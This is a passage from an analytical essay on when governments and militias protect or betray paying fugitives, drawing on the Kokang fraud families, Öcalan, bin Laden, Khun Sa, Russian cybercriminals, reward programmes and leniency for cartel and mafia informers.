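China got the handover mostly through pressure, with a reward attached. By 30 January the army had little reason to keep sheltering the leaders, even if China had offered nothing, because they no longer held any territory and their presence annoyed Beijing. The army could have let them escape to Cambodia or another part of Myanmar, but it put them on a plane to China because it valued Chinese goodwill.

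It is harder to tell whether China gave anything in return. The army badly needed the ceasefire, but it came nearly three weeks before the January handover, so it can't have been a reward for prisoners already delivered. Beijing might have made the handover a condition of the ceasefire, but the agreement's published terms don't include one. Min Aung Hlaing had also been lobbying for an official visit to China, but Crisis Group found that Beijing was still unwilling to invite him two months after the handover.

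China increased its support for the junta in August 2024, after the rebels had taken the city of Lashio and the junta looked as if it might fall. China reportedly closed border crossings and cut supplies to the rebel armies, and the MNDAA declared a ceasefire. Yamaguchi attributes the shift to China's fear of disorder and of American influence over the opposition. China would probably have done this even without getting the Kokang prisoners. Still, it would have been awkward for China to rescue a government that was openly sheltering Bai Suocheng.

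The same shift helped other fraud bosses. USIP wrote in September 2024 that China had eased its pressure on the junta and that the industry was recovering quickly in new places. The junta had given up the families China cared about most but kept its arrangements with other militias.

### What happened to the families in China

Chinese courts have dealt with the families one at a time. The table shows where each case stood in mid-October 2026. The sums are what courts found or, for the Liu family, what prosecutors alleged.

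| Group | Fraud and gambling money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ming | More than 10bn yuan | Eleven people executed in January 2026 |
| Bai | More than 29bn yuan | Four people executed in February 2026 |
| Wei | More than 12.2bn yuan | Three death sentences and three life terms in October 2026, at first instance |
| Liu | More than 10.6bn yuan | Prosecutors had brought charges by October 2025; case still open |
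| Xu Laofa | More than 1.1bn yuan | Death sentence with a two-year reprieve, upheld in May 2026 |

The eleven in the Ming case included Ming's son and granddaughter, as well as Wu Hongming, who led an allied syndicate (Regan and Harvey, *China executes 11 members of gang who ran billion-dollar criminal empire*). The court held the group and its allies responsible for the deaths of 14 Chinese citizens.

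Bai Suocheng, whose defection in 2009 began the arrangement, received a death sentence in November 2025 but died of an illness before it was carried out, according to HK01's *緬北電騙白家案 白所成一審後病亡 白應蒼等4人伏法*. His son Bai Yingcang was one of the four people executed. World Journal's *「殺人祭天」緬北魏家3主嫌一審判死 果敢4大家族案全進司法程序* reports 16 executions in the two cases, apparently because it counts the father.

On 13 October 2026, two courts in Fujian province sentenced 61 members of the Wei group. Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026) reports prison terms of three to 24 years for 55 of them. Wei Huairen, who had commanded the border guards, was one of the three sentenced to death. Xinhua's *Chinese court upholds verdict for fraud gang in northern Myanmar* (2026) reports that the appeal in the Xu case failed.

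Almost everything public about these trials comes from Chinese courts and state media, and the Ming trial was closed to the public, so the exact sums deserve some caution. The punishments are not in doubt, and they matter for anyone else in the same position. Escobar could bargain for a comfortable prison in his own country, but a Kokang boss who expected to die in China had every reason to pay his next protector whatever he had left. Hundreds of syndicate leaders went looking for new protectors.

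### Where the same pressure met other protectors

Many of them went to Karen State, on Myanmar's border with Thailand. The Border Guard Force there had allied with a Chinese criminal network some years earlier and turned its headquarters into a centre for fraud and gambling. While China was arresting prominent Kokang figures in the autumn of 2023, the company behind Shwe Kokko, the best-known site, appointed new managers, opened a new website and began an advertising campaign. Other bosses from Kokang built a compound called Taichang Park farther south with another armed group linked to the army.

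The Karen militia had the same patron as the Kokang families and was in the same business, and China had been complaining about both since May. But the militia was far from the Chinese border, and no armed group in its area relied on China for weapons and was ready to take the territory, as the MNDAA was in Kokang. The militia also controlled an important road into Thailand, and the army's defeats in the north had probably made the militia more valuable as a client.

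The fraud bosses in Karen State also gave China less reason to pursue them. USIP reported that their compounds were recruiting fewer Chinese workers and looking for victims elsewhere, especially in the United States. A state will offer a protector less for a client who has stopped harming it. This helps the client only if no other state starts pursuing him, and in early 2024 the United States had put far less pressure on the junta than China had.

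Chinese pressure eventually reached the Thai border. In 2025 China, Myanmar and Thailand set up a joint mechanism against the compounds, and more than 7,600 Chinese fraud suspects were sent home from Myanmar that year, according to UA.News' *China sentences three Myanmar-based gang leaders to death*. World Journal reports that demolition crews have since torn down all 630-plus buildings at KK Park, a large compound near the town of Myawaddy. Neither report names a leader of the Karen militia among the people sent to China. A protector loses least by giving up workers and buildings, since it can replace both.

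Thailand extradited She Zhijiang, the Chinese-born businessman behind Shwe Kokko, to China, so the militia did not hand him over. The militia could use its guns to protect him only on its own side of the border, and he had left. Its loyalty to him was therefore never tested, and the business it had built with him continued without him.

The case of Chen Zhi, who ran a large business group in Cambodia, is closer to Kokang because his host country gave him up. HK01 reports that Chinese police had brought him to China by January 2026, but not what Cambodia received in return. Cambodia had not lost a district to Chinese-backed rebels, so a protector can evidently give up a client of this size without a military defeat. We can't infer much from his case about what China must offer or do to get a client handed over without knowing whether Chen had been paying Cambodia for his safety and why it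 no longer considered him worth keeping.

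## When do governments refuse to give up a fugitive they shelter?

Escobar, Noriega and the Kokang families are well known partly because they fell. A fugitive whose protector keeps the bargain may live out his life without anyone abroad learning whom he paid. These three cases, which all ended badly for the client, therefore cannot show how often protectors betray their clients.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 fugitives buy protection and their protectors betray ten of them. If newspapers report eight of the ten betrayals but only nine of the 90 arrangements that hold, readers will hear of 17 cases and conclude that almost half of all protectors sell out, when only one in ten does.

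The record can also understate how often protectors betray their clients. A protector who secretly informs on a client wants to keep that hidden, and the police may credit the arrest to their own detective work. An arrangement that still holds may also end later. Survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, can account for these unfinished cases. It counts each one for the years it has lasted so far, without assuming that it will last forever.

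Nobody seems to have assembled data on when governments refuse to give up fugitives who pay for their safety. The closest research covers governments that support rebels or terrorist groups, where the client is an organisation that often fights the protector's enemies in return.

### How much pressure do protectors face?

*Turning off the Taps* (Karlén 2019) applied survival analysis to the support that states gave rebel movements between 1975 and 2009. Threats and sanctions from other states seemed mostly ineffective at ending this support. It was more likely to end when the supporting government had no ethnic ties to the rebels, and many governments withdrew it around the end of the Cold War. Those withdrawals suggest that a client can become useless to its protector because of events that have nothing to do with either of them.

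The finding on threats needs some care, because states presumably threaten the governments that have already ignored quieter requests. The threatened governments would then be the most stubborn protectors. A government that gives way after a polite conversation isn't counted in the data as having yielded to a threat.

Threats are also rare. *Introducing the Response to Sponsorship Dataset* (Kınay Kılıç, 2025) records how 58 states reacted to 102 governments that supported rebels against them between 1991 and 2010. Each of the 3,719 observations covers one year of one government's support for one rebel group. In 51 per cent, news reports and other sources show no response from the state under attack. In another 40 per cent, it used only non-coercive measures, such as talks or extradition requests. It used sanctions, threats of force, military action or other coercion in only about 9 per cent.

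Kınay Kılıç warns that some of the apparent inaction may reflect missing information, especially about covert operations. Even so, most of these protectors could apparently go years without facing a serious threat. Sheltering a fugitive for a long time is weak evidence of loyalty if nobody tried very hard to make the protector stop.

### Does a safe haven make a group safer?

*A blessing or a curse* (Carter, 2012) used newly collected data on terrorist groups and their state sponsors. Sponsors' resources helped groups hold together internally, but when a sponsor provided a safe haven, the state under attack was more likely to destroy the group by force.

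Carter suggests that these sponsors have a reason to inform. A government sheltering a terrorist group may expect the group's enemy to bomb or invade, and it can avoid this by telling the enemy where the group is. If he is right, some protectors that seemed loyal were informing on the groups they sheltered. However, his result shows only which groups were in more danger, not who gave them away.

A safe haven can also expose a group without any betrayal. Camps are easier to watch than scattered cells, and leaders who feel safe receive visitors. In October 1998 Turkey's ambassador in Damascus complained to Syrian officials that they were sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). According to documents published in Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan's high-profile exit from Syria*, the ambassador listed the dates on which British and Italian politicians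 had met Öcalan there that summer. Turkey could therefore tell which city he was in without a Syrian informer.

The groups that receive support may also differ from those that do not. Rubin and Malone (2024) examined armed groups active from 1970 to 2012 and found that foreign sponsorship often went together with escalation into civil war. But sponsorship added little to their predictions once they accounted for the groups' own characteristics, such as combat experience or a political wing. This does not refute Carter, because they were predicting civil war rather than destruction, but it raises the possibility that capable, dangerous groups attract both safe havens and attacks.

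### Governments too weak to comply

Some governments are unable to give up the people on their soil. Pearlman and Atzili, in *Triadic Coercion* (2018), study what happens when a state threatens or attacks another state to make it act against an armed group on its territory. They trace Israel's use of this strategy since 1949 against Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority, and look more briefly at India and Turkey.

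They conclude that the strategy can work only against a government with a minimum level of strength. Its leaders must be united enough to decide that stopping the group is in the country's interest, and they need the police and the authority to do it even if the decision is unpopular. Weakness makes a government easier to coerce in an ordinary dispute, but it is an obstacle here because the threatened government has to stop the group itself.

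Pearlman and Atzili's best example is Egypt. In the early 1950s Palestinians raided Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. According to Pearlman and Atzili, both King Farouk and the officers who overthrew him wanted to prevent the raids, but neither controlled the Gaza Strip well enough to do so. After the Suez War of 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser's government was much stronger, and it stopped attacks from its territory.

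The comparison is useful because the country and the border stayed the same. But Nasser also learned from the war how powerful Israel's army was, as Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge, so he had a stronger motive as well as better police. We cannot tell from Egypt alone how much each mattered.

During Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, Israeli decision-makers knew that Lebanon's government might be unable to stop the group. The Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages until its government took responsibility. When a minister asked whether that government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly answered that this was "not my business".

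Nabih Berri, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament, reportedly promised Israel in secret that he would stay neutral if it did not attack his Amal movement, a rival of Hezbollah. Israel attacked Amal anyway. A protector or bystander gains nothing by cooperating if he expects the same bombing either way.

Turkey's treatment of its southern neighbours also fits the argument. Turkey could threaten Syria's government, which controlled its own capital. In northern Iraq, which Baghdad did not control, the Turkish army attacked the PKK directly in three large operations between 1995 and 1997 (US Department of Defense, 2025).

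A pursuer can sometimes strengthen a weak government. According to Kınay Kılıç, India trained Bhutan's army in 2003 before Bhutan attacked anti-Indian rebel camps on its territory. South Asian Voices applied the theory to Bhutan and Pakistan and also found that the government's strength mattered. But it noted that Pearlman and Atzili want a fuller study of India before anyone relies on that case.

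*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) focuses instead on how much leverage the threatened party has over the final target. Its cases include Israel's failure in the 1990s to make Lebanon, the threatened party, restrain Hezbollah, the target. Leverage is a better thing to ask about when the target is a single fugitive, because a government that could never disarm Hezbollah might easily arrest a banker in a hotel. Inability to act is therefore a well-supported explanation for a government's failure to give up a client who has an army, but a much less convincing one if he has only a few bodyguards.

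States often put pressure on governments that did not choose the client. Kınay Kılıç estimates that the chance of coercion rose from 7 to 18 per cent when rebel leaders found refuge in a country that was not intentionally supporting them. Some of these countries were presumably unwilling to act, but others were unable to, so threatening them would have done little good.

### Why Syria sent Öcalan away

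Öcalan's war with the Turkish state had killed more than 30,000 people by 1998. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kurdish Question in Turkish Politics* (2001) says he had been in Damascus since 1979, while Al Majalla says he sought refuge there in 1985. Syria's leaders did not share his cause. According to Al Majalla, they wanted to use him as a bargaining chip in their disputes with Turkey, which controlled the waters of the Euphrates and supported Syria's Muslim Brotherhood.

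Syria sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the PKK's leader, for years despite Turkish complaints. *Turkish-Syrian Relations* (Makovsky and Eisenstadt, 1998) describes a record of broken Syrian promises to stop helping the PKK. Syria's vice president, Abdulhalim Khaddam, wrote that he had persuaded Öcalan to leave in July 1996. Öcalan stayed, and Syria let the matter drop.

On 1 October 1998 President Hafez al-Assad received a message from Turkey's president, Süleyman Demirel, threatening military action. *Turkey's global strategy* reports that Turkey sent 10,000 troops to the border. That is a small force for an invasion, but the Washington Institute points out that most of Syria's army was in Lebanon and on the Golan Heights, facing Israel, and that Assad never reinforced the Turkish border. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, went to Ankara to mediate and reported that the Turks would not back down.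 Öcalan left for Greece on 8 October.

Khaddam explained that Syria might risk a war for its own central causes but not for Öcalan. He was justifying a decision he found painful, and he may have made his reasons seem neater than they were. The minutes of his last meeting with Öcalan, which Al Majalla also obtained, show much the same priorities. Khaddam agreed with Öcalan that Turkey and Israel were using the PKK as a pretext, then asked him how they might remove that pretext. When Öcalan said he was willing to leave, Khaddam asked how soon.

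Öcalan asked Syria to use its political contacts to help him find another country. Khaddam refused because Syria had protected Öcalan for years by telling everyone that he was not there, and arranging his departure would have exposed the lie.

Turkey's ambassador had asked Syria either to hand Öcalan over or to expel him, adding that "Turkey will take it from there". Syria expelled him, which avoided the shame of delivering him to his enemies. On 20 October the two governments signed an agreement in the Turkish city of Adana. Syria promised to keep Öcalan out and to ban the PKK, but the agreement did not mention the Euphrates. Syria seems to have gained little immediately except the end of the threat, so pressure alone was apparently enough to make it stop protecting him. Öcalan went from Greece to Russia and Italy, and Turkish agents seized him in Kenya in February 1999.

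Syria could have expelled Öcalan as easily in 1996 as in 1998, and it was no more sympathetic to his cause in 1996. The main change was that keeping him had become much more dangerous. Turkey had also grown closer to Israel, so Syria had more reason to fear a war on two fronts. The case is good evidence that a protector who wants a client only for leverage will give him up when the threat becomes believable. But it is only one case, and Karlén's global results suggest it was unusual.

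### Why the Taliban kept bin Laden

Sudan's Islamist government sheltered Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, for about five years, while he invested in farms and construction there. Under pressure from the United States and its Arab allies, it told him to leave, and he settled in Afghanistan in 1996. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that took Kabul later that year, refused to give him up despite sanctions and then an American ultimatum.

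The pressure intensified after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, killing more than 200 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and offered a $5m reward for bin Laden. In October 1999 the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban surrender him, and the following month it froze their assets abroad and restricted their flights. It added an arms embargo in December 2000.

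The Taliban were poor, but they were probably strong enough to expel Osama bin Laden. They had been able to suppress their farmers' most valuable crop. After their leader, Mullah Omar, banned the growing of opium poppies in July 2000, the area under cultivation fell by about nine-tenths within a year, by UN estimates. Arresting bin Laden might have meant a fight with al-Qaeda's armed men, but the Taliban had far more fighters.

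The Taliban also had practical reasons to keep bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001 for the US government, estimated that al-Qaeda had been giving the Taliban about $20m a year. Al-Qaeda fighters also helped the Taliban in their civil war against the Northern Alliance, and two days before the attacks, al-Qaeda agents killed the Alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud. At the monthly discount factor of 0.95 used in the earlier examples, continuing payments of $20m a year have a present value of about $33m. The American reward was $5m until September 2001 and $25m afterwards, so it would have been worth less than the payments even if the Taliban government had been able to collect it.

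But money cannot explain why the Taliban still refused when refusing meant losing their government. On 20 September 2001 President George W. Bush told them to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate. This threat was more believable than Turkey's had been in 1998. The Taliban asked for evidence and, after the bombing began on 7 October, offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if it stopped. Bush rejected the offer, and by early December the Taliban had lost Kabul and Kandahar.

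Omar gave a religious reason. That September he told Voice of America that giving bin Laden up would mean the Taliban were not Muslims. He added that if they had feared attack, they could have surrendered him the last time America struck them. The 1998 missile strikes had evidently not frightened him, and he may have expected another short bombardment.

Surrendering bin Laden would have hurt Omar at home, since he claimed religious authority over his followers and would have been handing a Muslim guest to a non-Muslim power. Assad had no such problem with Öcalan, a Marxist whom he had never admitted to sheltering. The damage to Omar may not have been prohibitive, though. In September 2001, an assembly of Afghan clerics recommended that the Taliban persuade bin Laden to leave voluntarily, which would have given Omar some religious justification for doing what Syria had done.

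The Taliban also had reason to doubt that they would be safe after giving up al-Qaeda. Turkey had asked Syria to hand over one man and stop helping one organisation, and its ambassador had agreed that expelling the man would be enough. Bush demanded all of al-Qaeda's leaders in Afghanistan, the closure of every terrorist camp and American access to the sites, and said these demands were not negotiable. If the Taliban expected war with the Northern Alliance to continue whatever they did, giving up al-Qaeda would have lost them an ally and might not have saved them.

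Ideology is the best explanation for the Taliban's refusal to give up bin Laden, but it is incomplete. Sudan's rulers were also Islamists, and they expelled him. They may have acted differently because they could expel him before he was famous and without sending him to America, or because he was less useful to them than he later became to the Taliban. Ethnic ties matter in Karlén's data, but they cannot explain the refusal, since bin Laden was an Arab and most of the Taliban were Pashtuns.

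Later events are some evidence that the Taliban's religious reason was sincere. The Taliban regained power in August 2021, and a year later an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in central Kabul. American officials said that senior members of the Taliban's Haqqani faction had known he was there, which the Taliban denied. If the Americans are right, part of the movement took the risk of sheltering an al-Qaeda leader again, even though the Taliban had lost power for twenty years after doing so the first time.

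### Khun Sa and the value of a kept promise

Burma's military government sheltered Khun Sa even though he had just given up most of what he could offer it. He had commanded the Mong Tai Army, which dominated the heroin trade near Burma's border with Thailand, and American prosecutors had charged him with importing heroin. In January 1996 he surrendered to the government with thousands of his men. The United States offered $2m for information leading to his capture and wanted him extradited, but Burma refused. He lived in Rangoon, reportedly with business interests, until he died in October 2007.

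Unlike Noriega, Khun Sa gave up his army in return for a promise he could not enforce, and the government protected him for more than eleven years. His surrender gave the government territory and removed an army it had been fighting, but it already had these benefits, so they should not have affected its choice to keep protecting him.

The government probably refused to send Khun Sa to an American prison partly because doing so would have given the leaders of other armed groups less reason to trust its word. It had made ceasefires with more than a dozen such groups since 1989, several of which also lived off the drug trade. Khun Sa may also have known which officers had taken money from traffickers, though little firm evidence about that is public.

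Washington also had little to bargain with. It had already cut off most aid after the army crushed protests in 1988, and it imposed its later sanctions over political repression, so handing over one trafficker would probably not have ended them. A reward of $2m was trivial for a government. China had much more to offer the same army when it wanted the Kokang leaders in 2024.

The comparison suggests that a protector can hold out easily against a distant state that has already used its main sanctions. States seem to know that distance matters, since Kınay Kılıç found them more likely to use coercion against neighbours. But the two Burmese cases are 28 years apart and differ in many other ways. This account of the government's motives is an inference from what it stood to lose, so it is less secure than the explanation for Syria, where the officials' own notes survive.

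### Russia's useful criminals

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so a refusal to extradite a Russian hacker is weak evidence that officials are protecting him. Their failure to prosecute him at home is stronger evidence.

In 2014 American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev with running GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that criminals had used to steal more than $100m. In February 2015 the State Department offered $3m for information leading to his arrest, then the largest American reward for a cybercriminal. Ten years later Russia had not announced an arrest, although journalists had traced him to a resort town on the Black Sea.

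The Dutch security company Fox-IT found that somebody had used Bogachev's network to search computers in Georgia, Ukraine and Turkey for secret government documents. An ordinary bank thief would have had little use for these. The searches suggest that Bogachev was giving Russian intelligence access to his victims' computers, willingly or not. If so, the intelligence service would lose a source if it arrested him, and it could expect a foreign court to learn about the arrangement if he ever left the country.

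Alternatively, Russian police may simply have had no reason to spend time on a case that would please only US officials, since they have generally shown little interest in hackers who avoid Russian victims. Usefulness is the hardest of these reasons to confirm, because intelligence services do not publish what their clients do for them, and the fact that a protector has kept a client does not prove that the client is useful.

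Russia did act against one criminal group, REvil, which locked companies' computer files and demanded payment to release them. In 2021 REvil extracted $11m from the meat producer JBS and then attacked customers of the software company Kaseya. President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to deal with such groups. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched the homes of 14 suspected members at the request of the United States. It said it had seized more than 426m roubles, foreign currency and 20 expensive cars.

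The raids came at the end of a week of talks between Russia and Western governments, while Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. Many observers took the raids as a sign of what Moscow could offer if the talks went well. Russia kept the suspects in its own prisons, so it could show goodwill without giving up control of them or of what they knew.

Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and by April a senior Russian security official had said that Washington had closed the channel for cooperation on cybercrime. The prosecution continued on narrower charges, mainly involving stolen payment-card data. In October 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. Another four received five-year sentences in June 2025 but were freed immediately because of time already spent in custody.

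The timing supports the view that the FSB sold out these clients, or at least showed it was willing to, when relations with Washington made it worthwhile. The timing does not prove this, because American officials had been supplying evidence for months and the police may simply have finished their work. The men's long detention shows that they did not regain their protection when the bargain with America collapsed. They still did better than Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the group whom Polish police arrested at the border in October 2021. Poland extradited him, and an American judge sentenced him to more than 13 years.

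## Do rewards and leniency make insiders talk?

The Taliban's leaders refused to give up bin Laden, but any guard or cook who knew where he slept could have chosen differently. A reward too small to win over a whole protecting group can be enough for one member, as the earlier calculation with ten insiders showed. States can offer insiders money or leniency (a reduced sentence or immunity). Money suits people who have little to fear from the law, and leniency suits accomplices.

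### How the United States pays for a tip

Congress created Rewards for Justice in 1984. According to the State Department's *Rewards for Justice Program*, the programme pays for information that prevents a terrorist attack on Americans, leads to an arrest or conviction, locates a terrorist leader or disrupts terrorist financing. A separate programme under the same law covers drug traffickers.

Michigan Public's *Will Luigi Mangione's tipster get the $60K reward?* (2024) explains that an informer cannot apply for the money; an American investigating agency such as the FBI must nominate him, which starts a legal review. A committee from several agencies then evaluates the information and makes a recommendation, which the secretary of state can reject. The secretary can also change the amount, according to a State Department text in Scoop's *Rewards for Justice*. In the version of the law on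 OpenJurist, any payment above $100,000 needs the secretary's approval, and the ceiling is $25m, with some exceptions. The secretary's decision is final, so an informer who gets less than he expected cannot sue.

Government employees, including foreign ones, cannot collect a reward for information they obtained through their official duties. This rule seems to exclude some of the people best placed to sell information. A police commander who learns a trafficker's address through his job may be ineligible, so a state that wants his help has to offer him something else, such as a promotion or a pardon.

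By 2012 the State Department had paid more than $100m to over 70 people, or roughly $1.4m each. It has since reported totals of more than $250m paid and 125 people rewarded. The largest payment, $30m, went to one man in Iraq, so the typical reward is smaller than the average. A sister programme for war crimes suspects, which accepts tips from a fugitive's family and friends, has paid about $8m in 25 cases, according to VOA. That is about $320,000 per case, still several times China's largest bounty on the Ming family.

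### Rewards that found the fugitive

Ramzi Yousef organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and then fled. The State Department's *Rewards for Justice* program credits a $2m reward with leading American and Pakistani authorities to him. Press accounts identify the informer as Istaique Parker, a student whom Yousef had tried to use in a plot to bomb airliners. Parker contacted American officials in Islamabad in February 1995, and within days agents arrested Yousef at a guest house. Parker already had a good reason to get away from a man who wanted him to handle bombs, so we can't credit the money alone, but it gave him a reason to go to the Americans instead of disappearing.

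The $30m payment is better evidence that money can buy a betrayal. On 3 July 2003, three months after the fall of Baghdad, the United States offered $15m for each of Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay. Nineteen days later American troops killed both in a villa in Mosul, and later that month Secretary of State Colin Powell approved the full reward. The US government did not name the recipient, but journalists and neighbours identified him as the villa's owner, Nawaf al-Zaidan. If they were right, he betrayed men he was sheltering. The sons of a fallen dictator could offer him little more, and American troops might have found them in his house anyway, so $30m far exceeded what he could expect to gain by continuing to shelter them.

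The United States offered $25m for Saddam himself on the same day, but five months passed before anyone found him. American officials said that the decisive information came from a captured associate under interrogation, and they did not pay the reward. Saddam was hiding near his home town among people with family and clan ties to him. His sons had apparently depended on an acquaintance in a city, which may explain why a smaller reward for each of them worked faster.

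Finding bin Laden took almost ten years after the reward for him rose to $25m. Airline groups added $2m, and Ideastream Public Media's *Who Gets The $27 Million Reward Offered For Bin Laden's Capture?* (2011) reported after his death that the money could go unclaimed. CNNMoney (2011) could not establish whether the government had paid any of it. American intelligence found his house in Pakistan by tracing a courier. Very few people outside the household knew who lived there, and those who did seem to have stayed loyal. An offer of $25m for his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, stood for about two decades.

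These cases cannot give a success rate, because the State Department keeps its sources confidential and publicises only some of the payments. The record is clearer for the FBI's Ten Most Wanted list. The FBI credits tips from the public with 163 of the 501 captures since 1950, almost a third, according to Tampa Free Press' *Millions For Most Wanted* (2026). But some of the callers would presumably have come forward without a reward, and many must have been strangers who recognised a face, whereas a client inside a militia's compound meets few strangers. In March 2026 the FBI raised its minimum reward for people on the list from $250,000 to $1m. A change in the share of captures that follow tips would be better evidence of how much rewards help.

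### Leniency for price-fixing firms

Evidence on leniency is stronger because researchers can compare outcomes before and after the law changes. Much of this evidence concerns price-fixing cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree to charge more. In 1993 the US Justice Department reformed its policy so that the first firm to confess and cooperate could count on escaping prosecution.

Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied when discoveries occurred. If leniency makes members confess, discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also discourages firms from forming cartels, discoveries should then fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found this pattern in the complete set of American charges from 1985 to 2005. He estimated that the detection rate rose by about 62 per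 cent and the rate at which cartels formed fell by about 59 per cent. Both estimates depend on his model of how cartels begin and end.

Most cartel members who apply for leniency do so after an investigation has begun, so their confessions are less voluntary than they sound. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) cites an estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of American applicants came forward at that stage. In the European Union, 184 of 338 applicants did, or 54 per cent. Among cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014, Zhou found that opening an investigation did not change how quickly members of that cartel applied for leniency, but it led to more applications in other markets where one of the same firms was also colluding. An official under investigation for protecting one trafficker might similarly hurry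 to inform on another before someone else did.

Researchers can count every cartel in laboratory experiments, where players act as firms that can agree on prices and then report one another. Harrington (2012) summarises several such studies, which generally find that fewer cartels form when the first to report escapes the fine. Some also find higher prices in the cartels that do form, perhaps because only the more stable ones survive. Bigoni and colleagues (2012), whom he cites, also tested paying the informer a reward, and prices then fell to about the competitive level. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who reports in real cases.

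Experiments on bribery are closer to the relationship between a client and a protector. *Letting the briber go free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested a proposal to give immunity to people who report an official for demanding a bribe. Immunity could reduce corrupt demands considerably, but it had less effect when the person reporting had little to gain or the official could retaliate. The players risked only small sums of money, as in the Bonn experiment on staff rotation.

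The studies show that price-fixers and students, who do not expect anyone to kill them for talking, respond when the first to talk escapes punishment and the worst reprisal is a financial loss. This finding also rests on the assumption that the informer would otherwise face punishment. Immunity from prosecution is worth very little to a general whose own courts would never try him, unless he expects to lose power or fears arrest abroad.

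### The Mafia's witnesses

Many members of Italy's mafias talked even though they expected reprisals. In 1991 Italy offered reduced sentences to members who gave useful information, and created a programme to protect them. A few had talked earlier, most notably Tommaso Buscetta, whose evidence helped convict 360 of 474 defendants in a mass trial in Palermo that ended in 1987. More than a thousand members talked after the new laws.

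Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2014), in *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, model the choice facing a member under investigation. With the letters changed to fit the earlier inequality, he talks if

(1 − a)J + L < qJ + t

Here J is the sentence he faces, a is the share of it that the state forgives, and q is his chance of conviction if he stays silent. L is again the harm he suffers for betrayal, here retaliation. The last term, t, covers everything else that makes a trial unattractive, such as public shame and his loss of trust in the organisation.

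Suppose he faces 20 years, has an even chance of conviction, and would serve only five years if he talked. Leaving t aside, silence means an expected ten years in prison. He therefore talks unless he fears reprisals more than he fears five years in prison. If corrupt officials cut his chance of conviction to one in four, silence also means an expected five years, and even a slight fear of reprisals keeps him quiet. If his chance of conviction is even but he fears reprisals more than he fears ten years in prison, full immunity is not enough, and the state has to protect him better or pay him.

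The model also explains why members rarely talk before the police investigate them. Until then, q is close to zero, so a reduced sentence is worth almost nothing to them. The same is true for a protector who has never been under investigation.

Leniency has a drawback, because a recruit who knows he can later trade information for a short sentence will work for a lower wage. In the model, the state's best policy therefore does not get everyone to talk. When there are two members, the state can usually offer each of them less, because each fears that the other will talk first. It may have to offer more if it needs both men's testimony to convict the boss. A client's protectors presumably make similar calculations when each has only part of the information needed to find him.

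To see whether the Italian laws worked, Acconcia and colleagues looked first at murders, because the police discover almost all of them. Mafia murders peaked at 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007. Robberies did not fall in the same way during the 1990s, nor did murders in regions with little mafia activity. Mafia murders fell in all four provinces that had the most of them, so the end of one gang war is unlikely to explain the decline.

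They then calculated the ratio of prosecutions to crimes the police reported. Prosecutors, rather than the police, handle what former members reveal, so this ratio should rise when more former members talk. In the four southern regions where the mafias are strongest, it rose by 0.116 a year for mafia cases between 1993 and 2005, but by only 0.029 a year for other criminal groups, whose members could not get the same leniency.

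Neither comparison isolates the effect of leniency. The provincial data on prosecutions begin after the reform, and Acconcia and colleagues accept that the government may have put more resources into fighting the mafias at the same time. In 1992 the Sicilian Mafia murdered the two best-known prosecuting judges, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded by isolating convicted mafiosi in prison. This isolation could have reduced violence and encouraged members to talk even without the 1991 laws.

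The model's prediction about q also has some support. The 2009 version of the study by Acconcia and colleagues covers ten judicial districts with a strong mafia presence from 2000 to 2007. When the acquittal rate was ten percentage points higher, about one fewer member per district joined the witness programme that year. With an alternative method, the estimate was nearly three fewer. Across a wider group of 17 districts, the basic estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

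Family ties are one reason to expect insiders to stay silent. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, recruits through blood relationships, and only about 100 of the 833 witnesses in the programme in 2008 had informed on it. Acconcia and colleagues take this as evidence of its cohesion, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because courts in Calabria also convicted fewer people of mafia membership. They convicted 547 between 1982 and 2001, compared with 2,124 in Sicily. On those figures, the 'Ndrangheta had about 18 witnesses for every 100 convictions and the Sicilian Mafia about 11. The comparison is rough because the dates differ, and silence may itself have kept convictions low.

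Some of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, never cooperated, despite several life sentences. They claimed to be protecting their honour. A boss who had ordered dozens of murders may also have had less to gain from cooperating, since he would have had to confess to them.

### Ismael Zambada's last meeting

Ismael Zambada helped run Mexico's Sinaloa cartel for decades without going to prison, and the United States was offering up to $15m for information leading to his capture. On 25 July 2024, American agents arrested him and Joaquín Guzmán López after the two landed in a plane at a small airport near El Paso, Texas. Guzmán López was a son of Zambada's old partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who was already serving a life sentence in the United States. Zambada said in a letter that Guzmán López had invited him to a meeting, where armed men seized him and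 forced him onto the plane.

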